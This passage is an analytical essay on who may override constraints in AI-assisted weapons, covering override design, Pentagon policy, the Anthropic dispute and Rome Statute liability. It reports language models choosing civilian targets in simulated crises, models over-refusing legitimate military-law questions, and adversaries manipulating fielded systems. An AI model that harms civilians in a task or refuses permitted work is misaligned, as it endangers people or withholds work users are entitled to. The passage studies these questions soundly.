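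Many alerts may deserve to be dismissed, so a high rate of dismissal does not prove carelessness. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians had dismissed about 53 per cent of some 157,000 alerts, and that reviewers judged roughly half of the dismissals appropriate. Clinicians dismissed a little under four in five of both the allergy alerts and the alerts about patients' kidney function, but the reviewers agreed with 92 per cent of the allergy dismissals and only 12 per cent of the kidney dismissals. The clinicians were apparently not separating useful alerts from useless ones.

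This evidence comes from professionals doing their real work, which makes it more relevant to combat in one respect than experiments with volunteers. However, a doctor can dismiss an alert alone with a click, while the 2009 design requires two people to override a block. Requiring a second person should make thoughtless overrides rarer, unless both have seen so many false alarms that they routinely approve each other's requests. Doctors may also find out later that a patient had a bad reaction, while an operator who fires at a building may never learn who was inside, so he has less chance to discover which warnings he should have trusted.

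### The machine and the legal adviser

Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to military commanders at the appropriate level. The adviser gives an opinion and the commander decides. Arkin and colleagues divide the work between machine and human in the same way. But Article 82 does not require a lawyer to review every attack, and a lieutenant at the front will rarely have one beside him. Software could warn him when no adviser is available.

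The munition can measure its distance from the hospital, search a list of thousands of protected sites and repeat the check whenever a vehicle moves, all faster than a commander could telephone a legal adviser. But it can use only what its sensors detect and what people have entered. The adviser may know that the staff evacuated the hospital last week, that another unit could attack the column on an empty road after dark, or that the commander lost two friends that morning. He may also be far away, however, and relying on the same mistaken reports as everyone else.

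An adviser can also explain how a rule applies to a particular case. If the commander asks whether a smaller warhead would make the strike lawful, the adviser can discuss the expected blast and the number of patients. The 2009 governor instead displays text that its designers wrote in advance, and in the cemetery simulation this text did not match the formula that blocked the attack. A language model could answer the commander's question, but its answer might be fluent and wrong, and a commander without legal training would struggle to notice.

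The adviser can also question the commander. Asking "How do you know that the column will leave at nightfall?" may do more good than a warning, because the commander has to produce his evidence and may find that he has none. Later, superiors can ask the adviser what he recommended and discipline him if he was negligent. But the adviser serves in the same organisation as the commander and may be reluctant to contradict him for the sake of his own career. Career concerns don't affect software directly, although the people who set its constraints do have careers to protect.

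If there is time, the system should send its warning to a legal adviser as well as the operator. The 2009 design notifies military lawyers only after the override has taken effect. If the lawyers were notified beforehand, they could stop an unlawful attack or confirm that the warning was a false alarm.

### Tests of language models

A language model might combine some of the adviser's flexibility with the speed of software, if it can recognise unlawful attacks. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts based on the 161 customary rules of the laws of war compiled by the ICRC. Each prompt openly asked for help with a violation. The researchers recorded whether each of eight models refused and whether it explained why.

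According to the summary in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 per cent. The models explained their refusals less consistently, and the best at this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an explanatory refusal rate of 80 per cent. Mavi and colleagues found that a standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations, but that requests in technical language or for computer code still exposed weaknesses.

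That weakness matters because orders to weapons are technical. A commander is likely to send coordinates, a type of target and a time rather than ask for help in killing patients, and the attack may be unlawful only because of who is in the building next door. The study shows that models can recognise an openly criminal request, but an operator could recognise one too.

A model can also refuse unlawful requests simply by refusing to discuss war at all. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests for this by measuring how often models decline to answer legitimate questions about military law and doctrine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 almost never declined. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of doctrine, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused some about the law of neutrality. These refusals are equivalent to false alarms. An operator needs to know a model's detection rate and false alarm rate, preferably from the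 same set of cases, to judge how much weight to give its warnings.

Models have done worse when they had to choose attacks themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also accepted more expected harm to civilians as the crises went on. Drinkall did not ask them to review anyone else's plans, and a model might spot a violation there that it would commit itself. Still, the results are a reason not to infer sound legal judgement from a high refusal rate.

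*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what a warning system would have to do. It uses 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, including cases with human shields and with military targets beside protected buildings. It scores nine models separately on whether they named the legal constraints that applied and whether their recommendations obeyed them. The leading commercial models' recommendations mostly complied, but those of small models broke the law at rates approaching 70 per cent. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to run on weaker hardware or withheld information. Violations were less common when a model reasoned explicitly before answering.

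A model inside a munition or a soldier's tablet would probably have to be small and would often have incomplete information. Its warnings could therefore be least reliable at the front, where legal advisers are also hardest to reach. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies with stronger ones, so current error rates may be much lower. An army would still have to test the exact model it planned to use, on the hardware it would run on.

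### When no warning appears

An operator may also take the absence of a warning as legal clearance. Kahn and colleagues call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Their experiment could not measure such errors, because participants always received advice before they could correct themselves. A better system may also make its users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

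In the illustrative calculation, the absence of a warning is fairly good evidence that an attack is lawful, since only 2 of the 884 attacks without one are unlawful. But suppose that people working without the system would notice half of the 20 unlawful attacks and let 10 through. If they rely on the system completely, stopping every attack it flags and checking nothing else, they let through only 2. If bad weather and outdated lists then reduce its detection rate from 90 to 40 per cent, they let through 12, more than they would without the system. Complete reliance is safe only if the machine detects more unlawful attacks than people would by themselves, and a test in good conditions cannot show that it will do so in bad conditions.

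A commander cannot legally treat the absence of a warning as clearance, because the principle of precautions still obliges him to verify the target. If a hospital is missing from the governor's list, the governor gives no warning about it, and the screen looks the same as when no hospital is nearby. A commander who is unsure what a legal adviser's silence means can ask the adviser whether he has looked at the plan.

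Designers could reduce the danger by replacing a green light with a short statement of what the system checked. The screen might show "No listed hospital within 200 metres. List updated in March. No information about people indoors." The operator would then know what he still had to find out. After a few hundred such messages he might stop reading them too, so armies would also need to test his attention. Airports test security staff by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. In training exercises, instructors could propose an unlawful attack, switch off the warning and see whether the operator objects.

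## Whether the operator, the commander or a political leader should decide

After the machine gives its warning, a person still has to decide whether to fire. This could be the operator who controls the weapon, the commander responsible for the battle, or a political leader such as a defence minister or head of government. None of them is suited to every override, because correcting an outdated list of hospitals takes different knowledge and powers from judging whether a nation is about to be destroyed.

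### Comparing the candidates

The table compares them on five criteria, using the munition that circles over rocket launchers beside a hospital.

| | Operator | Commander | Political leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the situation | Sees the target but little beyond it | Knows what other weapons and units could do | Knows the state of the war and of diplomacy, but hears about the target from others |
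| Time needed to decide | Seconds | Minutes or hours | Often hours |
| Political legitimacy | None of his own | Authority delegated by the government | Holds public office and acts for the state |
| Distance from the fight | In a trench or on another continent | Usually some way behind the front | Far away |
| Exposure to later judgment | Superiors and military courts | The same, and also for what his subordinates do | Voters and parliament, rarely a court |

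Some of the operator's knowledge is lost when a decision moves up the chain of command. The operator may report three vehicles at the hospital gate, one of them possibly an ambulance, and the minister may hear only of three vehicles. The minister can ask questions, but he doesn't know which details people have left out. But the operator can't tell from his screen whether artillery could hit the vehicles after dark or whether an ally is about to enter the war.

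A decision to override a constraint and let a weapon fire can usually take time, because the weapon holds its fire in the meantime and an hour's delay usually just means losing the target. The delay is more serious if the target is a launcher that is already shelling a town. An override to stop the weapon has to work within seconds, so the operator needs that power, whoever holds the power to let it fire.

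Political legitimacy matters most when the decision is to break the law on behalf of a whole people. An elected head of government can claim to speak for the citizens who would suffer if the country fell, but not for patients in an enemy hospital, who had no vote. The leader's mandate may justify accepting risks for his own side in order to spare those patients, but it gives him no special right to kill them.

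Distance can help or harm a decision. A soldier whose friends have just died under rocket fire may want revenge and fear for his own life. A minister in the capital is spared both pressures, but he may think of the patients only as a number in a briefing, and he has to worry about public opinion. Distance did not lead Churchill to stop the bombing of German cities in time. A drone operator on another continent is as safe as the minister and still sees what happens to the people he attacks. In that respect, he may be better placed to decide than either the soldier or the minister.

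A head of government is much harder to punish than an operator, although voters can remove a head of government if they learn what he ordered. Britain's wartime government avoided the voters' judgment by not admitting that it was targeting civilians. A politician who makes the decision is therefore accountable only if someone keeps a record of it that he cannot erase.

These differences are a reason to divide the authority by the kind of constraint. If a constraint rests on a factual mistake, such as the old location of a hospital that moved last month, the commander can correct it with the operator's help and a lawyer's advice. If it comes from the rules of engagement, the headquarters that issued them should lift it. If a treaty allows a waiver and names a rank, an officer of that rank must decide. Only a political leader could plausibly claim that a nation's survival justifies breaking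 the law, and that justification would be moral rather than legal.

### A statesman's emergency and an operator's key

In their 2009 design, Arkin and colleagues take the possible case for an override from Walzer, but they would ideally give the two override keys to the operator and his immediate superior, neither of whom can judge whether a nation is about to fall.

The superior's key is also a weak check on the operator's. The superior probably looks at the same screen, faces the same danger and wants to complete the same mission, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes. An operator who doubts an order to enter his code must refuse the person who writes his performance reports. Both people may also want to fire without either having considered the question Walzer asks.

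Someone defending the design could reply that the two soldiers would only carry out a decision made above them, as nuclear crews do. An American president decides whether to launch, and the crews who turn the keys have no authority to make that decision. Since the 1960s the United States has also fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that open only with a code from higher authority. Arkin and colleagues, however, describe no such code for their override, and under their procedure two authorised people near the bottom of the chain of command are enough.

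A better defence is that most overrides would correct constraints that were mistaken or stricter than the law, rather than respond to a supreme emergency. The operator and his superior are a sensible pair to make those corrections. But this defence changes the proposal, because local keys that exist to correct mistakes should be unable to lift the ban on attacking civilians, and Walzer's argument does not justify building them.

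Engineers could add a third key for the head of government. The leader's code would name the targets, expire after a fixed time and be permanently recorded. The commander and the operator would keep their own keys and could still refuse. Each person would judge what they know most about, with the leader assessing the emergency, the commander the alternatives and the operator the target. But a state that installed such a key would be equipping itself to commit war crimes.

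A political leader who believed that his country faced a supreme emergency would not need the third key, because a government planning a whole campaign has time to change its weapons' constraints between missions. The government would need engineers, lawyers and officers to make the change, any of whom could object or resign, and the delay is an advantage for a decision this grave.

### Thresholds for civilian deaths

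Armed forces already use the number of civilians they expect a strike to kill to decide how senior the approving official must be. These thresholds are policy limits within the rule of proportionality, so no official, however senior, can lawfully approve a strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive. A strike below the threshold can also be unlawful. Killing ten civilians to destroy one parked truck would probably be excessive whoever approved it, while destroying a missile about to hit a city could justify more than thirty deaths.

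During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved all of them.

The rule may still have restrained planners. A planner who has to justify a strike to the defense secretary may choose a smaller bomb, wait until people have left the building or drop the idea, and none of this would appear as a refusal. He may also be tempted to estimate 29 deaths instead of 31. To measure the rule's effect, one would have to know how many strikes planners changed or abandoned because of it. But the approvals show that Rumsfeld was no stricter than his commanders about the strikes that reached him, so moving a decision up the chain of command doesn't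 guarantee more restraint.

Israel gave officers lower in the chain of command more authority after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to a December 2024 investigation by Patrick Kingsley and colleagues in The New York Times, the military issued an order that day allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The targets could include ordinary fighters as well as commanders. In earlier wars in Gaza, the military had only rarely let officers risk ten or more civilian lives.

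The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the attack, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. It described the war as unlike others because of the scale of the attack, Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians and its tunnel network.

The reply has some merit, since the law fixes no number of deaths, and circumstances like these can affect both the value of a target and the precautions that are feasible. But killing an ordinary fighter usually brings less advantage than killing a senior commander, so a limit that is lawful for a strike on a commander may be far too high for a strike on a fighter. An officer who treats 20 deaths as an allowance has not made the judgment the law requires of him. The order alone cannot show how often officers did this, so one would have to examine individual strikes.

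Limiting the civilian deaths allowed in each strike does not limit the total. If officers approved 100 strikes and each killed 20 civilians, 2,000 civilians would die, even though no single approval allowed more than 20 deaths. Kingsley and colleagues reported that the military also set a daily limit on the number of civilians at risk across all strikes, but removed it two days later. A mid-ranking officer is well placed to judge an individual strike, but someone more senior has to monitor the total.

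An engineer could program either threshold into a weapon. The weapon would estimate the civilian deaths and require a code from someone of the necessary rank. But who made the decision would then depend on the software's estimate. If the sensors could not detect 40 people sheltering in a basement, the decision might go to a captain when the rules reserved it for a minister.

### What the Pentagon reserves for senior officials

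Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials decide whether the armed forces may develop and field an autonomous weapon. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for approval, told reporters that the 2023 revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibited no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

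Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that testing was realistic, that operators can understand the weapon and that lawyers have reviewed it. One exemption covers weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises them.

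In cases of urgent military need, these officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers only that review. Under other paragraphs of the directive, the armed services must still conduct a legal review of the weapon that addresses the laws of war. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must still follow those laws and the rules of engagement. The deputy secretary can therefore use the waiver to speed up a weapon's approval, but not to authorise an unlawful attack.

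*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, passed by Congress and listed in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". Telling an outside body about a waiver exposes the official who granted it to later judgment, at least by legislators.

The directive contains no procedure for using an override to make a weapon fire. It uses "override" to mean an operator's power to intervene when a weapon would otherwise continue by itself, and describes supervised weapons as those whose attacks an operator can stop. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or request further input from its operator.

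Permanently removing a constraint might still require the senior officials' approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms or intended targets take it substantially outside what they approved, and deleting the munition's constraint against striking hospitals would arguably do that. But if the officials had already approved a design with an override, soldiers could use the override without asking them again. The officials' best opportunity to decide who can use it therefore comes before the weapon reaches the front.

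They may have had few such opportunities. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon first issued the policy, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was still saying little about such reviews four years later. As with the threshold of 30 deaths in Iraq, the requirement may have worked by leading people to design weapons that did not need approval, or it may have had little effect.

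### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

A revised American doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the country's forces decide what to attack, could change what operators do. The Pentagon approved it in April 2026 but did not publish the text. Bloomberg News obtained access to it, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

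An operator who starts an attack has to form some reason for it. If software starts the attack and he only monitors it, he can only stop it, and only in the time the software leaves him. The drone simulations by Holbrook and colleagues suggest that many people would defer to the machine even without time pressure, so he might seldom use his power to stop an attack.

The doctrine leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for compliance with the laws of war and the rules of engagement. But a commander responsible for hundreds of attacks started by software will know less about each one than if he had ordered it himself. He would keep his legal authority without much of the knowledge that made him suited to hold it.

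The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that using AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. It also includes expanded material on reducing harm to civilians, added weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help prevent mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

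A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That could be true of current systems, since the new chapter is about future ones. Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive allows senior officials to approve weapons that select and attack targets without further input from an operator.

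### The order to revise the directive

President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. The revised directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not specify which members of that chain may override a weapon's constraints.

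Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Pentagon could study the risks properly in 90 days. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident so that an ally would withdraw access to its bases or airspace.

Others have focused on what the directive should cover. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. The definition affects who decides, because if software in a headquarters picks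 the targets and a simple drone flies to them, senior officials who review only the drone will miss the software that made the important choice.

Hegseth's revision of the directive does not seem to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the revision without announcing it. It had approved the targeting doctrine without disclosing it, and Trump's memorandum provides for a classified annex. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new headquarters to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together by October 2027, but did not mention a revised directive. The 2023 directive remains the latest public version, though it may no longer be in force.

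### Whether a supplier may set limits

A company that supplies a weapon's software could also limit what the weapon does. It might write a restriction into the contract, train an AI model to refuse certain tasks, or keep the ability to switch the software off. The government would then need the company's agreement to use the weapon as it wanted.

This question led to an open dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude models and supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. In January the Pentagon decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

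On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then ordered officials to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than the law, since no treaty bans such weapons and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits them after review. The limit resembled a rule of engagement, which can also be stricter than the law, except that a private company had set it. At least on the face of its policy, the Pentagon was not asking for permission to break the laws of war, because "any lawful use" excludes unlawful attacks.

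The Pentagon argues mainly from legitimacy and accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, and soldiers answer to them through the chain of command, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". It seems wrong for a company to be able to overrule an operator who has to answer for an attack. The company also knows nothing about the particular battle, and a soldier under fire can't wait for its lawyers to interpret a contract. Depending on one supplier would be dangerous if it could withdraw its software during a war.

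Anthropic's case rests partly on its knowledge of its own technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and a general can't work out from his knowledge of the battlefield how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a truck. An "any lawful use" standard also gives limited protection when the rules for autonomous weapons are unsettled and the government decides, often in secret, what it considers lawful. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine calls for ethical guidelines but does not include them.

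The Pentagon could answer that it has its own testers, and that doubts about a model's reliability are a reason to test it before use, not to let the manufacturer decide how to fight. That is a good argument against giving a company control over weapons that soldiers already depend on, but a much weaker one against letting a company decide what to sell. A manufacturer that refuses to make landmines does not take command of an army, which can still buy them from someone else or make its own.

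A limit that both sides know about before they sign is easier to defend than a power to intervene later. If a company says before the sale that its model can't be used in autonomous weapons, the government can plan accordingly. A company that disabled a munition in flight because it disapproved of the war would be making a decision that belongs to people with public authority and better information. But the government went further than ending a contract when it tried to stop other contractors from dealing with Anthropic. Such a penalty could discourage other developers from admitting that their systems are unsafe for a particular use, which commanders need to know.

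Trump took the government's side in his June memorandum, which directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They may grant exceptions for up to a year, but must personally report each one in writing to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum specifies who may exempt a supplier more precisely than the public directive specifies who may lift a weapon's constraint in combat.

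The clause clearly covers a remote off-switch, but it is less clear whether it covers a restriction that the government knew about and accepted when it bought the system. Suppose a company sells the munition with a hospital constraint that only the company's engineers can change. The Pentagon would have good reason to object, because the hospital may move and a commander should not have to ask the company to update its location. But if only the government can change the constraints, it can also remove the ones that protect civilians.

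The government could instead ask the supplier for a few constraints that neither of them can lift during a mission, such as a block on firing at people whom the software recognises as prisoners. The supplier would gain no control over operations, because the government would have chosen the constraints. The armed forces would lose no lawful option, provided the constraints blocked only what the law prohibits and the software recognised prisoners reliably. The same memorandum requires military AI to comply with applicable laws, so such constraints would fit its policy.

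## Who answers in law after an override

If a government keeps the power to lift a weapon's constraints, the people who use that power may stand trial for what the weapon then does. Suppose a defence minister orders the army to destroy a column of rocket launchers and fuel trucks that night, regardless of any software warning. The column has parked beside a full hospital. The launchers have no rockets left and are heading to a depot, so destroying them would bring little advantage. The munition's software blocks the attack and displays a warning that burning fuel will reach the wards. The commander passes on the minister's order, the operator and his immediate superior enter their codes, and sixty patients die.

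States agree that machines cannot be accountable for breaches of the laws of war (Boulanin and Bo, 2023, *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*), but it is less clear how courts would hold people to account in practice.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

The operator aimed at the launchers, not the patients, so the likely charge is launching a disproportionate attack. The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes. It requires that the accused launched the attack intentionally, knowing that the harm to civilians would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Under the First Additional Protocol, the harm need only be "excessive" for an attack to be unlawful. An attack can therefore breach the laws of war without being a crime the court can punish.

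Article 30 of the statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator need not have wanted the patients to die. But according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2022), many scholars read the article as requiring him to have been practically certain that they would. On this reading, recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.

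Under the protocol, the accused must have acted "wilfully", which international tribunals have taken to include recklessness but not carelessness. If the operator thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the fire would reach the wards, a court applying the protocol might convict him, but the International Criminal Court probably would not. The International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which help its judges apply the statute, also appear to require that the accused judged the harm clearly excessive, although the judges assess this from the information he had. An operator who knew about the patients could still say he thought the attack justified the harm.

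### From the console to the ministry

Article 25 covers people who commit a crime alone, jointly or through someone else. The weapon could not fire without both codes, so a prosecutor would probably charge the operator and the second key-holder as joint perpetrators. The second key-holder may also have ordered the crime if he told the operator to enter his own code. Convicting the second key-holder only of aiding the crime would be harder, because the prosecutor would have to prove that he acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and he may just have wanted to finish the mission.

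The commander is liable for ordering the attack if he knew what it would do to the patients. If he gave no order, he may still be liable under Article 28 for crimes by forces under his effective control. The prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crime and did not take all reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report it. A commander who receives the record of the override the next morning and files it without acting could be convicted for failing to punish or report the crime, if his failure to control his forces had led to it.

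"Should have known" is a much easier standard to meet than the knowledge required to hold the operator liable. Miller, a US Army lawyer, stresses in *Command Responsibility* (2021) that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them. They cannot rely on a superior's assurance that a weapon is reliable if they should have known that it wasn't. Miller would apply this to unexpected acts by the weapon itself. That is difficult under Article 28, which covers crimes committed by the commander's forces, because a machine has no intent and so cannot commit a crime. An override makes the article easier to apply, since the people who entered the codes may have committed a crime.

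Article 27 applies the statute equally to heads of state, ministers and members of parliament, so the minister's office does not protect him, nor is it in itself a reason for a shorter sentence. But an order to destroy rocket launchers is lawful on its face, so the prosecutor must show that the minister knew about the hospital. If he did not order the attack and was not effectively acting as a military commander, Article 28 also sets a more lenient standard for him than for a general. He is responsible only if he knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. A minister whose staff told him only about "three vehicles" may therefore escape conviction.

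The engineer who wrote the hospital constraint faces little legal risk, because the constraint worked. Another engineer built the override, which had lawful uses, and supplying it is not aiding a crime unless he meant to facilitate one. He would face more legal risk if he had removed the constraint after the minister told him of a plan to attack hospitals, because Article 25 covers intentional contributions to a group's crime by someone who knows what the group intends. Boulanin and colleagues think the liability of an engineer who was merely careless years earlier would depend on whether the law punishes recklessness or negligence.

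### Orders, threats and emergencies

The operator may say that he was obeying orders. Article 33 allows this defence only if he had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, but not every order to commit a war crime, so a soldier can attempt this defence after a disproportionate attack.

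Article 31 excuses a person who acts under a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm to himself or someone else. He must act reasonably to avoid the threat and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is avoiding. An operator might qualify if his superior threatened to shoot him on the spot, but fear of losing a promotion would not be enough.

The same article allows self-defence, the defence of others and, in war crimes cases, the defence of property essential to a military mission. The danger must come from an imminent and unlawful use of force, and the response must be proportionate. Taking part in a defensive operation is not enough by itself. Empty launchers on their way to a depot pose no such danger. If they had been about to fire on a town, the operator would have had a stronger plea, but the greater military advantage of destroying them might have made the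 attack lawful anyway.

The Rome Statute contains no exception for a supreme emergency. A minister who attacked civilians to save his people would probably rely on its rule about threats, which covers threats from circumstances beyond a person's control. In 1997 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that being threatened could not fully excuse a soldier for killing innocent people. The soldier in that case, Dražen Erdemović, had shot dozens of unarmed men near Srebrenica. The statute, adopted the following year, does not exclude killing from its rule, so the minister's plea is at least arguable. However, he would be asking judges to excuse a planned attack under a rule that seems meant for people with no time or freedom to choose. He would also be asking them to free him from responsibility for an act that Walzer calls murder even when a leader has to commit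 it.

### The logged warning as evidence

Without a log, the operator could say that he thought the hospital was a warehouse. Article 32 excuses a mistake of fact, even an unreasonable one, if it means that the accused lacked the required knowledge. He can hardly claim that mistake if he acknowledged a message reading "hospital 150 metres from target, sixty patients inside, fire will reach the wards". If the message included a warning that the attack would be illegal, it also weakens his plea that he was obeying orders, because he has to show that he did not know the attack was illegal.

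The judges must decide whether the attack was unlawful, because the log does not prove that it was. They may find that the software's constraint was stricter than the law, or that the operator had good reasons to distrust it. If most of his previous warnings had been false, as in the earlier calculation, he could plausibly say that he read this one and did not believe it. An army that wants to use its logs as evidence therefore also needs to record how often its warnings are right.

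A vague message such as "possible protected site" would also help the defence, because it gives no indication that anyone will die. The governor in the 2009 design by Arkin and colleagues checks prohibitions before it estimates civilian harm, so the log might show only that the operator knew a hospital stood within 200 metres. It would not show that he expected sixty deaths, which the prosecutor has to prove. To be useful in court, the warning should state the expected harm and the evidence for it, even when another rule has already blocked the attack.

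The log also records the people at the console more reliably than those above them. The minister may have given the order by telephone, and the commander may have passed it on in person. Unless the software requires the operators to enter who ordered the override, the clearest evidence will be against the two most junior people involved. But the log can also protect them, for example by showing that the second key-holder refused twice before his commander threatened him.

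### The state's own responsibility

A state can be responsible for the attack even if no court convicts anyone. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, individual criminal responsibility does not affect state responsibility, and *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* describes the two as concurrent and complementary. Another state has to show that the attack breached an international obligation and that the people who carried it out acted for the state. Soldiers and ministers act for the state even when they exceed their instructions.

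The claimant state must prove a breach, but it does not have to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected, not on the number of people who died. The United States holds that accidental harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation of the laws of war. Switzerland argues that a state remains responsible for unlawful harm by its autonomous weapons, including when they malfunction. This disagreement matters less after an override, because the harm followed from a decision. Boulanin and colleagues write that a state would presumptively be responsible for harm that its agents foresaw but ignored. A logged warning is good evidence that the agents foresaw the harm.

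Once two of its soldiers had read about the danger and entered their codes, a state could hardly plead force majeure, the defence that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply with its obligation. The state may also be responsible for earlier failures, such as poor training or, if it has joined the protocol, an inadequate legal review of the weapon. If a private company wrote the faulty software, the state would answer for its own inadequate review even if the company's conduct was not attributable to it.

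The usual remedy is compensation, which governments sometimes pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, but it did not accept legal liability. No court tried anyone from the ship.

### Does an override narrow the responsibility gap?

The responsibility gap is the claim that no human can fairly be held responsible for some acts of autonomous machines. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) bases this claim on the fact that decisions are divided among the machine, its developers and its operators, none of whom has direct and meaningful control. The claim seems not to apply to an override, because identifiable people looked at a particular attack and chose it.

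Boulanin and colleagues expect most unlawful harm from autonomous weapons to come from users who neglected precautions, since few people will program a weapon to attack civilians. Such neglect is not a war crime in itself, though a court may treat it as evidence of intent. It is also unclear whether an operator commits a crime merely by failing to stop an unlawful attack. As SIPRI notes, the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. By contrast, a person who overrides a block has acted, and if they read a good warning, they also knew what they were doing.

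The person who overrides a block may know much less if the machine's data are false. Suppose the software blocks an attack near a hospital under its 200-metre rule but reports that the hospital is empty, because someone entered the wrong evacuation date. The two key-holders believe the report, override the block and kill the patients. They thought they were firing beside an empty building, and this mistake of fact excuses them. Because they committed no crime, their commander cannot be liable for one under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The override therefore does not narrow the responsibility gap. Miller argues that an error is truly unforeseeable only the first time, and that a commander who keeps using a faulty weapon without an investigation may be criminally liable. That is a sensible standard, but under the Rome Statute a prosecutor would still have to prove that someone knew enough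 to have committed a crime.

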